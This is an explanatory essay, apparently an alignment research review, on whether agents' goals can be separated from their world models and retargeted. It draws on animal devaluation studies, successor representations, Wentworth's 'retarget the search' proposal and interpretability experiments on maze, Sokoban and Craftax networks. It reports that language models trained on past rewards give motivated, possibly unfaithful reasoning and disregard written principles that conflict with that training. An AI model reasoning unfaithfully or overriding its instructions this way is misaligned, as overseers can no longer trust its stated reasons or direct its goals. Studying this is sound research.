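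These models' bias came from their past rewards and persisted when their instructions changed, unlike the bias of the people who feared a shock. But the scores measure the models' stated reasons, not their predictions. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from *unfaithful* reasoning, where the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model's reasoning could be both faithful and motivated if the process that led to its answer was distorted. A judge can't determine this from the text alone.

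A model that chose the immediate benefit over the later one wrote, "I may not even need it in a year". If the model would have thought this less likely before training, the rewards have changed its prediction. Or it may have written the sentence only because it fitted the answer it was about to give, as a salesman might say that stocks are running low without believing it.

Researchers could test this by asking the two oppositely trained copies how likely someone is to still need a certain thing in a year, without asking for a recommendation. If the copies gave different probabilities, and each copy's answer favoured the choice it had learned to make, training would probably have changed their predictions. If they gave the same probabilities, the distortion might appear only when they had a choice to justify. The researchers could then ask again while the copies were making a decision, and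 reward both for accurate forecasts.

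## Can animals and people plan at once for something they newly want?

A programmer can give a planner a new evaluator directly. Psychologists can't do this to a rat, but they can make it ill after a meal so that it goes off the food, or give it drugs that make it crave salt. They then test it in three steps:

1. The animal learns how to get something, or which signal predicts it.
2. The researchers change how much the animal wants that thing.
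3. They watch what it does with the old lever or signal, but don't let it have the thing.

Withholding the thing in step 3 stops the animal from learning by trial and error that its old behaviour no longer suits it. If it changes its behaviour straight away, it must have combined what it learned in step 1 with what it wants now, which means it stored that knowledge separately from its old goal. A failure to change is harder to interpret, because the animal may not know what its action leads to, may not have discovered that it wants the thing less, or may know both but not use that knowledge when it acts.

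### A maze learned without food

An early experiment of this general kind changed the reward rather than the animals' wants. In *Introduction and removal of reward, and maze performance in rats* (1930), Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had always found food, and Ormrod (2008) adds that it later did better than them. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout without any reward and began to use that knowledge when they had a reason to. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

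The experiment tests dependence through history, because it gave rats with different past rewards the same goal. After one meal in the maze, rats that had gone ten days without food there caught up with the others. But the two groups' maps may still have differed, as long as both contained a route to the food. The unrewarded rats also made somewhat fewer errors as the days passed, so they may have had some reason to reach the end, such as getting out of the maze.

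### A food that rats have gone off

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Adams and Dickinson then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again but got no food, those with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others.

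Since both groups had acquired an aversion, the difference can't come from a general loss of appetite. Adams and Dickinson checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong. They got the same result whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within a session. No rat had ever received a food it disliked by pressing the lever, so the rats must have remembered which food the lever produced. This procedure, *outcome devaluation*, became the standard test of whether an animal acts for the sake of a result.

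### Rats that suddenly want salt

The rats in that experiment had learned to dislike the food before the test. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether rats could respond to a want they had never had. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever slid into the cage, the rat received a solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

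Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that imitate the effects of a severe lack of salt. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times as often as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers much as before. None of the rats had yet tasted the salt solution in their new state. When they tasted it later that day, they liked it, but this didn't make the lever any more attractive.

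Several days later, when the rats' salt balance had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction. They had enjoyed the strong solution the last time they tasted it, so their most recent experience can't explain the change. Robinson and Berridge describe the attraction of a signal with a formula. Leaving out later events, it is

attraction = learned value + log *κ*

where *κ* represents the present state of the body and brain. In the state in which the rat learned about the signal, *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is zero. If the learned value is −2 and *κ* rises to 150, the attraction becomes about −2 + 5 = 3. But if *κ* raised the attraction of every signal, the rats should also have become keener on the lever that predicted nothing. It has to apply specifically to salt, and that requires the rats to have remembered which lever meant a salty taste. Their memory of the taste was therefore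 separate from their old dislike of it.

This shows that a rat can re-evaluate a prediction at once, but not that it can plan at once. The salt had always arrived whatever the rat did, so nibbling the lever didn't produce it. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats that lacked salt failed to repeat actions that had once produced it, until they had tasted salt in their new state. In other experiments, rats did press a lever more when they associated it specifically with salt, perhaps because the lever itself had become attractive. A planner may therefore have all the knowledge it needs and still not act on it, because its evaluator doesn't yet rate the result as good.

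Salt may also be a special case. Wild animals often run short of it, so evolution may have prepared rats to want it when they need it, and rats may not adapt as quickly to a goal their ancestors never had. Robinson and Berridge also gave the rats the salt solution whether they wanted it or not. A rat free to choose would have avoided something so disgusting and might never have learned what predicted it.

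### Habits that outlast the goal

Rats don't always adjust to a change in what they want. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe the usual finding that, after moderate training, rats press a lever less for a food they no longer want, but after much longer training, they keep pressing. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a *habit* and explain it by a direct link between a situation and a response, which works without predicting the result. A rat with this habit may still know which food the lever brings and dislike that food. So the habit shows only that the rat isn't using its world model, not that the model depends on its old goal.

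De Wit and colleagues failed to produce this effect of training in people in five experiments, though one would expect people to form habits in the same way. Volunteers learned to press pedals or keys to avoid something unpleasant or earn something they wanted. The researchers then removed the threat, announced that some winnings had become worthless, or let people eat one snack until they wanted no more of it.

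| Result of responding | People | Least training | Most training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 96 trials per signal |
| Earning coins in a game | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Earning snacks (New York) | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
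| Earning snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average |

People adjusted in all five experiments. When the researchers disconnected the electrode from one wrist, for example, responses to that wrist's signal fell by 74 percentage points, while responses to the other signal fell by 2. More training didn't reliably weaken this adjustment. In the noise experiment, a group with 48 trials per signal differed somewhat from the group with 4, but the group with 96 did not.

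The snack experiments closely followed a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, the only earlier one to have produced habits in people through extra training. In the snack experiments, volunteers still pressed for the unwanted snack to some extent, but no more after three days of practice than after one. De Wit and colleagues suggest that the noise and stress of the brain scanner used in the 2009 study may have made it harder for people to keep their goals in mind. Three days may also be too short, since people in a diary study they cite took 66 days on average to form a new habit. They also cite a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room.

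Later attempts to induce habits in people have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people who trained longer on a phone game adjusted less when the outcome lost its value. But the most engaged players, who had more practice and more rewards, were more likely to adjust. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports producing inflexible responses in about an hour, though it excluded roughly half the participants in one experiment and 30% in another. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it, and didn't detect habits.

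So people can usually abandon a simple action as soon as they stop wanting its result. But in these experiments they needed to remember only one step, such as which pedal stopped which shock. A plan with many steps is harder to revise, because the value of each step depends on what the person will do afterwards.

### A table of future visits

An agent can work through all the later steps every time it plans, which is slow, or store the value of each place for its current goal, which is quick but useless when the goal changes. In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed a compromise, the *successor representation*. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains, the agent stores a table of how often it expects to visit each place, from each starting point, if it follows its current policy. It can then calculate the value of any starting point:

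value of a starting point = sum over places of (expected visits to the place × reward there)

*Reward Bases* derives this from the usual definition of value. Let **r** list the reward at each place, let *T* contain the probabilities of moving from one place to the next under the current policy, and let *γ* be the discount on later rewards. The values are then

**V** = **r** + *γT***r** + *γ*²*T*²**r** + … = (*I* + *γT* + *γ*²*T*² + …)**r** = *M***r**

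*I* stands for the agent's current place, and *M* is the table of visits. The rewards appear only at the end, so the agent can replace them and keep the table.

Suppose a woman regularly walks from her home over a bridge to a market, where her walk ends. Leaving out the discount, her table is

| Starting from | Visits to home | Visits to bridge | Visits to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 1 | 1 |
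| Bridge | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Market | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The market is worth 10 to her and the other places nothing, so setting out from home is worth 1 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. One day she loses interest in the market but starts to enjoy the view from the bridge, which is worth 3 to her. The same row of the table now gives 1 × 0 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 3. She gets the right value at once, even though she has never taken the walk for the view before.

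Now suppose that she still wants to go to the market, but a friend drops her off at the bridge and she finds the far end closed. She changes the row for the bridge to 0, 1, 0. The row for home still contains a visit to the market, so setting out from home still seems worth 10 when it is worth nothing. An agent of this kind updates the row for a place when it moves on to the next one, by taking the next place's row and adding one visit to the place it just left. She hasn't walked from home to the bridge since it closed, so to correct the row for home she would have to take the walk again or go over it in her head.

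### Changed rewards and changed paths

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people make this kind of mistake. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the task. People first saw two sequences of three pictures, each of which led to a different reward. Call them A1–A2–A3, worth 10, and B1–B2–B3, worth 1. Next, they saw only the later part of each sequence, from A2 or B2 onwards, with one of two changes:

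- *Changed reward*: the pictures came in the same order, but the A sequence now paid 1 and the B sequence paid 10.
- *Changed path*: A2 now led to B3, which still paid 1, and B2 led to A3, which still paid 10.

Finally, people chose whether to start at A1 or B1. B1 was the better choice after either change, but they hadn't seen A1 or B1 since the change, so they had to work this out.

Someone who had stored only the values of A1 and B1 would wrongly prefer A1 in both cases, while someone who worked through the steps again would choose B1. Someone with a table of visits would choose correctly when the reward changed but not when the path changed, because the table would still predict a visit to A3 from A1.

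In two studies, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed paths. They conclude that people may use something like a successor representation, and describe the result as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". A person with such a habit considers the future, but partly through outdated predictions. The evidence isn't decisive, since people might find it harder to learn a new order of pictures than a new reward. The result could also arise if people sometimes work through the steps and sometimes rely on stored predictions.

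### Old goals in the table

The table depends on what the agent has usually done, not on what it wants now. Suppose steps lead down from the bridge to a park, and the woman has taken them on only 1% of her walks because she nearly always wanted to go to the market. Her table predicts 0.01 visits to the park from home. If she now wants to visit the park, and being there is worth 10, setting out seems worth only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If the effort of the walk counts as 1, she stays at home. She knows where the steps are, and would take them if she were already standing on the bridge. But the table's prediction from home is based on her past choices at the bridge, so it doesn't reflect the different choice she would make there now.

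Her predictions therefore depend on her history but not on her current goal, like a forecast of gym visits based only on past attendance. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad and colleagues' participants also had difficulty when a change required a new policy.

Rats may carry over old destinations in a similar way. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which rats explored before there was any reward. In one, Karn and Munn let some rats explore a maze until they reached the place where food would later be. They gave others about as much time but took them out wherever they happened to be. Both groups later learned to find the food faster than rats that hadn't explored, and the first group learned fastest.

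Sutherland and Linggard ran a similar experiment with rats that had to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. Rats that already knew the correct location learned fastest. Rats that had learned a wrong location were at first slower than rats that had never been in the pool, but soon overtook them. Their earlier experience misled them about where to go but still helped them find their way around.

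Menezes and colleagues simulated these experiments. An agent with a successor representation learned fastest after exploring towards the future goal and more slowly after exploring without a fixed destination. In some versions, it was slowest at first after exploring towards the wrong place. An agent with another kind of model didn't show these differences. This makes the successor representation a plausible explanation, but a simpler one is that the rats in the pool may have had a neutral map and expected the platform to be where they had last found it. Rats in the maze may have learned that researchers took them out at a certain place, and wanted to go there.

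### One map for many goals

The woman could avoid her mistake if her predictions allowed for better choices later on. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, propose a way to do this with a single stored map. The agent has a *default policy*, which gives each option a probability before the agent considers its goal. It can depart from this policy, but pays a penalty that grows with the size of the departure:

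penalty = sum over options of (new probability × log(new probability / default probability))

If the default is to turn towards the park half the time, the penalty for going there for certain is log 2, or about 0.7. If the default is to turn that way 1% of the time, the penalty is log 100, or about 4.6.

The penalty makes the best plan much easier to calculate. If nothing along the way has a cost, the value of a starting point is

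exp(value) = sum over destinations of (default chance of ending there × exp(reward there))

A successor representation also takes an average over destinations, but of the rewards themselves. Taking exponentials first gives the best destination far more weight, so the result comes close to what the agent would get by choosing well. The default chances don't depend on the goal, so the agent can use the same map, which Piray and Daw call the *default representation*, for any set of rewards at the destinations. For the woman who wants to visit the park instead of the market, the different methods give

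| Method | Value of setting out for the park |
|---|---|
| Successor representation, 1% of walks to the park | 0.1 |
| Successor representation, 50% of walks to the park | 5.0 |
| Default representation, 1% of walks to the park | 5.4 |
| Default representation, 50% of walks to the park | 9.3 |
| Working through every step | 10.0 |

Piray and Daw tested the method on simulated decision trees with seven levels, two options at each point and random penalties. The method found paths with total penalties almost as low as those of the best paths, using a default policy that treated all options equally. They also argue that a stable map fits the brain better than a successor representation does. If grid cells encoded a successor representation, their firing patterns should keep changing as an animal's choices change, and Piray and Daw say the evidence is against this. But a default representation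 still needs updating when the world changes, for example when the far end of the bridge closes.

The drawback is a bias towards the default. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to its default probability times exp(value). If two options have equal defaults and one is better by 1, the agent chooses it 73% of the time. Suppose long training has given a rat a 99.9% default probability of pressing a lever. If not pressing becomes better by 3, the rat refrains only 2% of the time, but if it becomes better by 10, the rat refrains 96% of the time. On this account, habits vary in strength, and an agent can overcome one when the alternative is sufficiently better.

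Whether past goals cause this bias depends on where the default policy comes from. Piray and Daw mostly used a default that favoured no option, which would not bias an agent toward its old goals. If the default comes from the agent's past behaviour, its old goals will still affect its choices, though less than they would through a successor representation learned from the same behaviour.

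## Can a trained network's planner be given a new goal?

Psychologists can make a rat want salt, but they can't open its brain and replace one goal with another. Researchers can come closer to this with a neural network, because they can read and edit every number in it. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed using this to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. He calls the strategy "Just Retarget the Search", and it has three steps:

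1. Find the network's internal concept of what it ought to pursue, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the process in the network that searches for plans.
3. Rewire that process to pursue the concept.

Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the *inner alignment problem*, the risk that a network learns a different goal from the one its developers trained it for, because the developers would overwrite whatever goal it had learned. They would still have to choose a good replacement, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong choice could be disastrous. He also expects they would have to build the new goal from the network's own concepts and repeat the rewiring during training, while the search was still forming.

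The proposal assumes that the network has suitable concepts and that its search would work for a goal the network wasn't trained on. The second assumption is a version of interchangeability.

### Why a network might learn a general search

*What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a broad range and returns a plan that does well by it. The process can start from constraints instead of proposing whole plans and discarding the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store might rule out most plans before thinking of a complete one by starting with her tightest constraint, a free hour in her calendar, and then picking a shop near wherever she will be.

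Wentworth expects trained networks to contain a search that can be given different goals, partly because such a search can help solve its own subproblems. For example, a program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A search that accepted only Seattle as a destination couldn't help with that step.

A fast search also needs heuristics for where to look first. Wentworth argues that these depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, it helps a busy woman to look for a free hour first, whether she is planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. General methods can also produce heuristics. One of them, *relaxation*, is to ignore most of a problem's constraints and solve what is left. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest way out is a straight line, so it makes sense to first try paths that lead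 towards the exit, wherever it is.

Finally, Wentworth argues that training favours compact solutions. If a few of a network's parameters are enough to produce a policy, the rest can take almost any value, so training has more ways to arrive at that policy. One search that serves many goals takes fewer parameters than a separate routine for each. In a comment on the essay, Ivan Vendrov objects that training favours small parameter values rather than short descriptions, and that if most parameters were free to vary, researchers should be able to shrink large models by far more than the factor of about two that they manage. He finds the point about heuristics persuasive, but thinks the point about subproblems applies only to *recurrent* networks, which can repeat a calculation on their own earlier results.

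Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, added that agents often meet situations they have never seen and so can't have memorised a response. If failure is fatal, these situations directly favour agents that can work out what to do.

### A simple search over a complicated model

Ruthenis's *Value Formation* describes a search with two inputs: a world model, and a list of features with the values they should have, such as a green front door and a cost under £50. The search returns the actions that, according to the world model, bring those features closest to the desired values. Ruthenis expects the search algorithm to be fairly simple and roughly the same for every goal, with most of the complexity in the world model.

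Even so, he doesn't think that an agent could switch to a new goal for free. Before it develops a general search, it will have learned many heuristics that recommend actions in particular situations. They contain knowledge that its world model lacks, like the knowledge of a chess player who makes good moves but can't explain them. The search can only use the world model, so an agent that ignored its heuristics and relied on search alone would lose much of its skill. Training improves an agent in small steps, so Ruthenis argues that it wouldn't produce such an agent. He expects the heuristics to take control of the search instead:

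- They choose the problems it works on, as when pain makes someone think only about how to stop it.
- They steer it away from certain plans, as when a man who is afraid of flying doesn't consider taking a plane.
- They override its answer, as when someone jumps back from a snake.

If an engineer gave this man the goal of reaching Sydney by tomorrow, he might still not think of flying. His search algorithm would work as well for the new goal as for the old one, but his old values would still affect which plans it considered. Ruthenis expects the search to gradually extract the knowledge in the heuristics and add it to the world model. An agent that had finished this process might be easier to retarget, because it could use that knowledge for any goal.

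### Which plans does the search consider?

Shah raised a related objection in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but most of its skill would lie in how it generated them. Retargeting the search would change how the model chose among its plans, but might not give it better ones to choose from. It could therefore miss good plans for its new goal, like the businessman who never thought of a protest.

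Shah also pointed out that if the whole system is a search for one fixed goal, training would tend to give it heuristics that work only for that goal. Losing them could make the search much larger, because the number of options at each step multiplies. Suppose a plan has eight steps with 30 options at each, which makes about 656 billion plans. A heuristic that narrows each step to 3 options leaves 6,561. If the heuristic fits a new goal less well and has to keep 6 options at each step to include the right one, there are 256 times as many plans to search.

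Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines a search through possible moves with specialised knowledge about winning. Suppose we want it to keep as many pawns as possible. It can search as before, since the rules haven't changed, but it judges positions by estimating who is likely to win. The endgame tables it can consult, which list the results of perfect play when few pieces are left, are also based on playing to win. With a king and a pawn against a lone king, the usual way to win is to advance the pawn to the far side of the board and exchange it for a queen, which is a blunder under the new goal because it uses up the pawn.

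If the tables and the method of judging positions count as part of the evaluator, replacing the evaluator would replace them too, but a good evaluator for the new goal may take a lot of work to produce. Counting the pawns at the end of a game is easy, but predicting in the middle how many will survive is much harder. The commenter expected that finding the new heuristics would need a separate learning process. A programmer can state the new goal in one line and still have a program that pursues it badly, as in the example of AlphaZero and the father who wants to lose to his daughter.

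Wentworth replied that relaxation can generate heuristics for new goals and that many existing heuristics would carry over. In chess, an undefended pawn is likely to be lost whatever the player's goal. Another commenter argued that a retargeted system needn't be the best at its new goal, only good enough. The commenter who had brought up Stockfish thought that being second best would matter under even moderate competition, because a system with heuristics made for its goal might outperform a retargeted one by as much as modern machine learning outperforms older methods.

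### Changing only the overall goal

Wentworth and Shah eventually realised that they had been imagining different systems. Shah had been thinking of a network that is itself one large search for ways to achieve a fixed goal, while Wentworth had in mind a network that uses search as a tool, giving it one subgoal after another. In Wentworth's system, the designers would change only the overall goal and let the system keep choosing subgoals. Shah said he saw no very strong reason why this would fail, though he still expected real systems to rely more on training in their domain and less on search.

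They also disagreed about whether an adult human's search could be retargeted. Shah doubted that this would be easy, even for someone who could understand and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, though the result would be very unlike a normal person. He gave the example of Benito, who helps run the online forum LessWrong. Within a couple of years, Benito had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, build a prototype of an office and moderate online debates. He did many of these things only once, so he can't have had a practised routine for each.

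This is good evidence that a person can plan for a wide range of subgoals. But Benito took on the tasks because they were part of his job, and his reasons for doing the job may not have changed. It would be harder to show that he could pursue a new overall goal equally well. He also had years of varied experience before he started, which many networks don't have.

### The cost of staying flexible

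Even if a network could learn a general search, it might do better without one because stored responses take less computation to use, as Beren Millidge points out in *Orthogonality is expensive*. Suppose planning afresh takes 1,000 units of computation per decision, while a trained policy takes 1 unit per decision plus 10 million units of training for each goal. The policy uses less computation overall after about 10,000 decisions with the same goal. An agent that will make a million decisions toward one goal should therefore use a policy, while one that gets a new goal every hundred decisions should plan afresh.

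Millidge concludes that we shouldn't treat a fully separable agent as the normal case or as an ideal. The future may contain a few very general systems if flexibility takes few resources, or many specialised ones if it takes a lot.

Wentworth's argument leads to a similar prediction about training, because he expects general search in systems that have encountered a wide variety of problems. Neither he nor Millidge gives much reason to expect it in a network trained on one game with one kind of reward. Most of the networks researchers have examined closely for goals and plans are of this narrower kind, including the three below.

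### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Suppose a taxi driver is taking a passenger to a hotel. If we tell her that the hotel is on a different street, we move her target. If we tell her to take the ring road, we change her plan. If we ask her to forget the hotel and give the passenger the prettiest drive she can, we give her a new kind of goal. The car takes a different route in each case, so we can't tell from the route alone which change we made.

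In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) moved the target of a 3.5-million-parameter network that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82% accuracy.

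They then looked at the network's *activations*, the numbers it calculates as it processes an image of the maze. About halfway through the network, these form 128 grids, or *channels*, of 16 × 16 numbers each. In 11 of the channels, high values marked the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in those channels with ones from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carried information about where the cheese was, though they also affected the move in other ways.

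Changing one of the 32,768 activations was often enough to send the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this effect, Mini and colleagues calculated the probability of each step on the direct path to the chosen square and took the geometric mean. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are per-step probabilities, not rates of reaching the square. If every step had a probability of 0.65, the network would walk straight to a square ten steps away only about 1% of the time, though it might also get there after some wrong turns.

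Putting real cheese on the square worked better than editing the channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Training had taught the network to head for that corner, which limited where Mini and colleagues could send it.

These edits changed where the network registered the cheese, not its goal. A second set of experiments came closer to changing its goals. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted it from the activations. This made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. Adding the difference didn't make the network more likely to go to the cheese. They also found a change to the activations that made it more likely to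 go to the top-right corner, and they could combine this change with the subtraction.

Mini and colleagues moved a target and shifted the balance between two goals the network already had, but they didn't give it a new kind of goal, such as visiting every dead end. They also didn't show that the network planned, because a network that had only learned which way to turn for each position of the cheese might respond to the edits in the same way.

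### Altering a plan in Sokoban

There is better evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that played on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The network had three recurrent layers and no built-in world model or search. It went through three rounds of calculation before each move and learned from 250 million moves.

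Bush and colleagues used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe used only a layer's 32 activations for that square, yet both did far better than similar probes that used the board. The network had therefore computed a good deal about its future moves that a simple classifier could not predict from the board.

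Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets. Bush and colleagues observed the network extending these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once. They compare this to *bidirectional search*, in which a program works from both ends of a problem until the two parts meet. In one puzzle, the network started with an obvious route, apparently detected that it wouldn't work, and built a longer one. In another, it rerouted a box to a different target.

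To check that the network was using these plans, Bush and colleagues edited the activations that represented them. They could steer the network into forming and carrying out plans the researchers had chosen. The plans also emerged during training at about the time the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. This makes it unlikely that the plans were just a by-product of moves the network had chosen in some other way.

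The edits changed the network's plan but not its goal, which was still to get the boxes onto the marked squares. The network already handles puzzles with those squares in different places, so its search can take new targets of the same kind. But the search may not work for other kinds of goal. If the goal were to keep the boxes as far apart as possible, there would be no marked squares to search backward from.

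*Searching for Goals*, a write-up of later experiments, reports that Taufeeque and colleagues (2024, 2025) also analysed this type of agent, which plans by bidirectional search. It describes retargeting as infeasible in Sokoban and therefore uses a game with more varied goals.

### Reflexes in a survival game

The game is Craftax, which resembles a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, and they earn a reward the first time they complete each achievement. The agent was a *transformer*, the type of network used in most language models, with about 5 million parameters, and it had been trained for a billion steps.

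The first method used linear probes to look for a representation of the agent's current goal. The probes predicted goals accurately, but so did probes that used only what the agent could see and was carrying, since its situation usually made the next task obvious. Editing the activations along the directions the probes had found didn't make the agent pursue other goals. The network might still represent its goal, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

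The second method changed the network's *weights*, the parameters that training adjusts. It had three steps:

1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a reward for just one thing, such as killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights.
2. Find the weights that changed most.
3. Move only those weights into the original agent.

Changing between 500 and 50,000 of the original agent's 5 million weights was enough to make it as good at the new task as the copy. But *Searching for Goals* suggests that the new weights mostly strengthened existing reflexes, such as mining coal on sight. The agent seemed to have different weights for different goals, with no common set that could be redirected to any goal. The write-up concludes that the agent's reflexes could be partly retargeted, but that it had no long-range reasoning that could be.

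The small number of weights may make the change look simpler than it was. The penalty favored changing few weights, and the transplanted ones came from 50 million steps of practice, 5% as many as in the original training. Because the agent had this practice, the experiment doesn't measure the loss from retargeting. The agent had also already earned rewards for most of the new tasks. The transplant therefore made it pursue some familiar goals more strongly, but doesn't show that researchers could install an unfamiliar one.

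### Goals stated in a prompt

People often give language models new kinds of goal by typing them. For example, they might ask for a plan for a wedding with forty guests, then for one that wastes as little food as possible. Wentworth defines general-purpose search only by the goal that goes in and the plan that comes out, so a language model that handles a broad range of goals well counts as having general-purpose search. Oliver Sourbut, a commenter, prefers to reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals, so by his definition a model that adapted a wedding plan it had read wouldn't necessarily qualify.

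For retargeting, it matters more how well the model does compared with one trained for the same goal. The mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues allow a rough comparison. With only the problem in its prompt, their base model did 18 percentage points worse on first attempts than the version trained for that goal, though it did better when both had many attempts. Some of the 18-point gap may reflect the base model's difficulty in following instructions rather than in planning.

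A goal in a prompt also doesn't replace the model's overall goal, if it has one. Like Benito with his tasks, a model may take on a user's goal because of dispositions it already has. Developers train models to be helpful, refuse certain requests and answer in certain ways, and these dispositions remain when the prompt changes. They could affect the model's planning as Ruthenis expects heuristics to, by determining which problems it works on, steering it away from some plans and overriding some answers.

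Trained dispositions sometimes override a new goal, as when Howe and Carroll's models increasingly disregarded written principles that conflicted with their past rewards. A language model can therefore be retargetable toward goals that its training disposes it to accept but hard to retarget toward goals that conflict with that training. To retarget it in Wentworth's sense, researchers would have to change whatever makes it accept or resist a goal.

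*Searching for Goals* suggests that agents built on language models might be easier to retarget than the Craftax agent, because they are trained on so much text that they may have learned goals about almost anything. That would support Wentworth's first assumption, that the network has suitable concepts, but it wouldn't show that the network uses a single search process for all those goals.

### From small networks to large ones

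Even the small language model that Howe and Carroll trained has 8 billion parameters, 1,600 times as many as the Craftax agent. The difference in training may matter more than size. The three game-playing networks each learned one game under one set of rewards, and storing responses should work well under those conditions. The Craftax agent's lack of retargetable search is therefore roughly what Millidge would predict, and it doesn't tell us much about a network trained on thousands of different tasks.

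The positive findings apply better to larger networks. Training produced a planner in the Sokoban network without anyone designing one, so it is reasonable to look for planners in larger networks. The maze network had several overlapping ways of tracking the cheese. If larger networks also represent a goal in several places, editing only one of those places may leave the old goal partly controlling the network's behavior.

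The methods may be harder to transfer. The maze and Sokoban networks laid out their activations like the board, so researchers knew where to look for a given square. A concept such as "what the user intends" has no such location. Vendrov's point about recurrent networks may also matter. The results fit his view, since the Sokoban network was recurrent and the Craftax agent was a transformer, but the games and training also differed. A language model that writes out its reasoning can read it back and continue from there, which gives it some of the advantages of a recurrent network.

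A better test would be to train one network on many kinds of goal but hold some back. Researchers could then give it one of the held-back goals, either in its input or by editing its activations, and compare its first attempts with those of a similar network that had been trained on that goal throughout.

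## Can beliefs and values be told apart?

Researchers must find an agent's current goal before they can replace it. A route planner stores its beliefs (the map) separately from its goal (the destination), so the two are easy to tell apart. It is less clear that every agent has separate parts for beliefs and values. Even unlimited observations of an agent's behavior alone might not be enough to distinguish them.

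### Trading beliefs against values

Suppose a woman thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely. Her utilities are

| | Rain (50%) | Dry (50%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Her neighbour thinks the chance of rain is 2/3, but his utilities in the rain are only half of hers:

| | Rain (67%) | Dry (33%) | Expected utility |
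|---|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 3 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 8 | 2.67 |

Both take an umbrella. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, uses this kind of construction to argue that beliefs and values are "dual", meaning that part of an agent's motivation can be moved between them without changing its choices. The neighbour's odds of rain are twice hers, but his utilities in the rain are half hers, which cancels the difference. His expected utility for any option is therefore two-thirds of hers, and they rank all options in the same order. They also make the same choices after hearing a weather forecast, because Bayes' rule multiplies both their odds of rain by the same number, so his remain twice hers.

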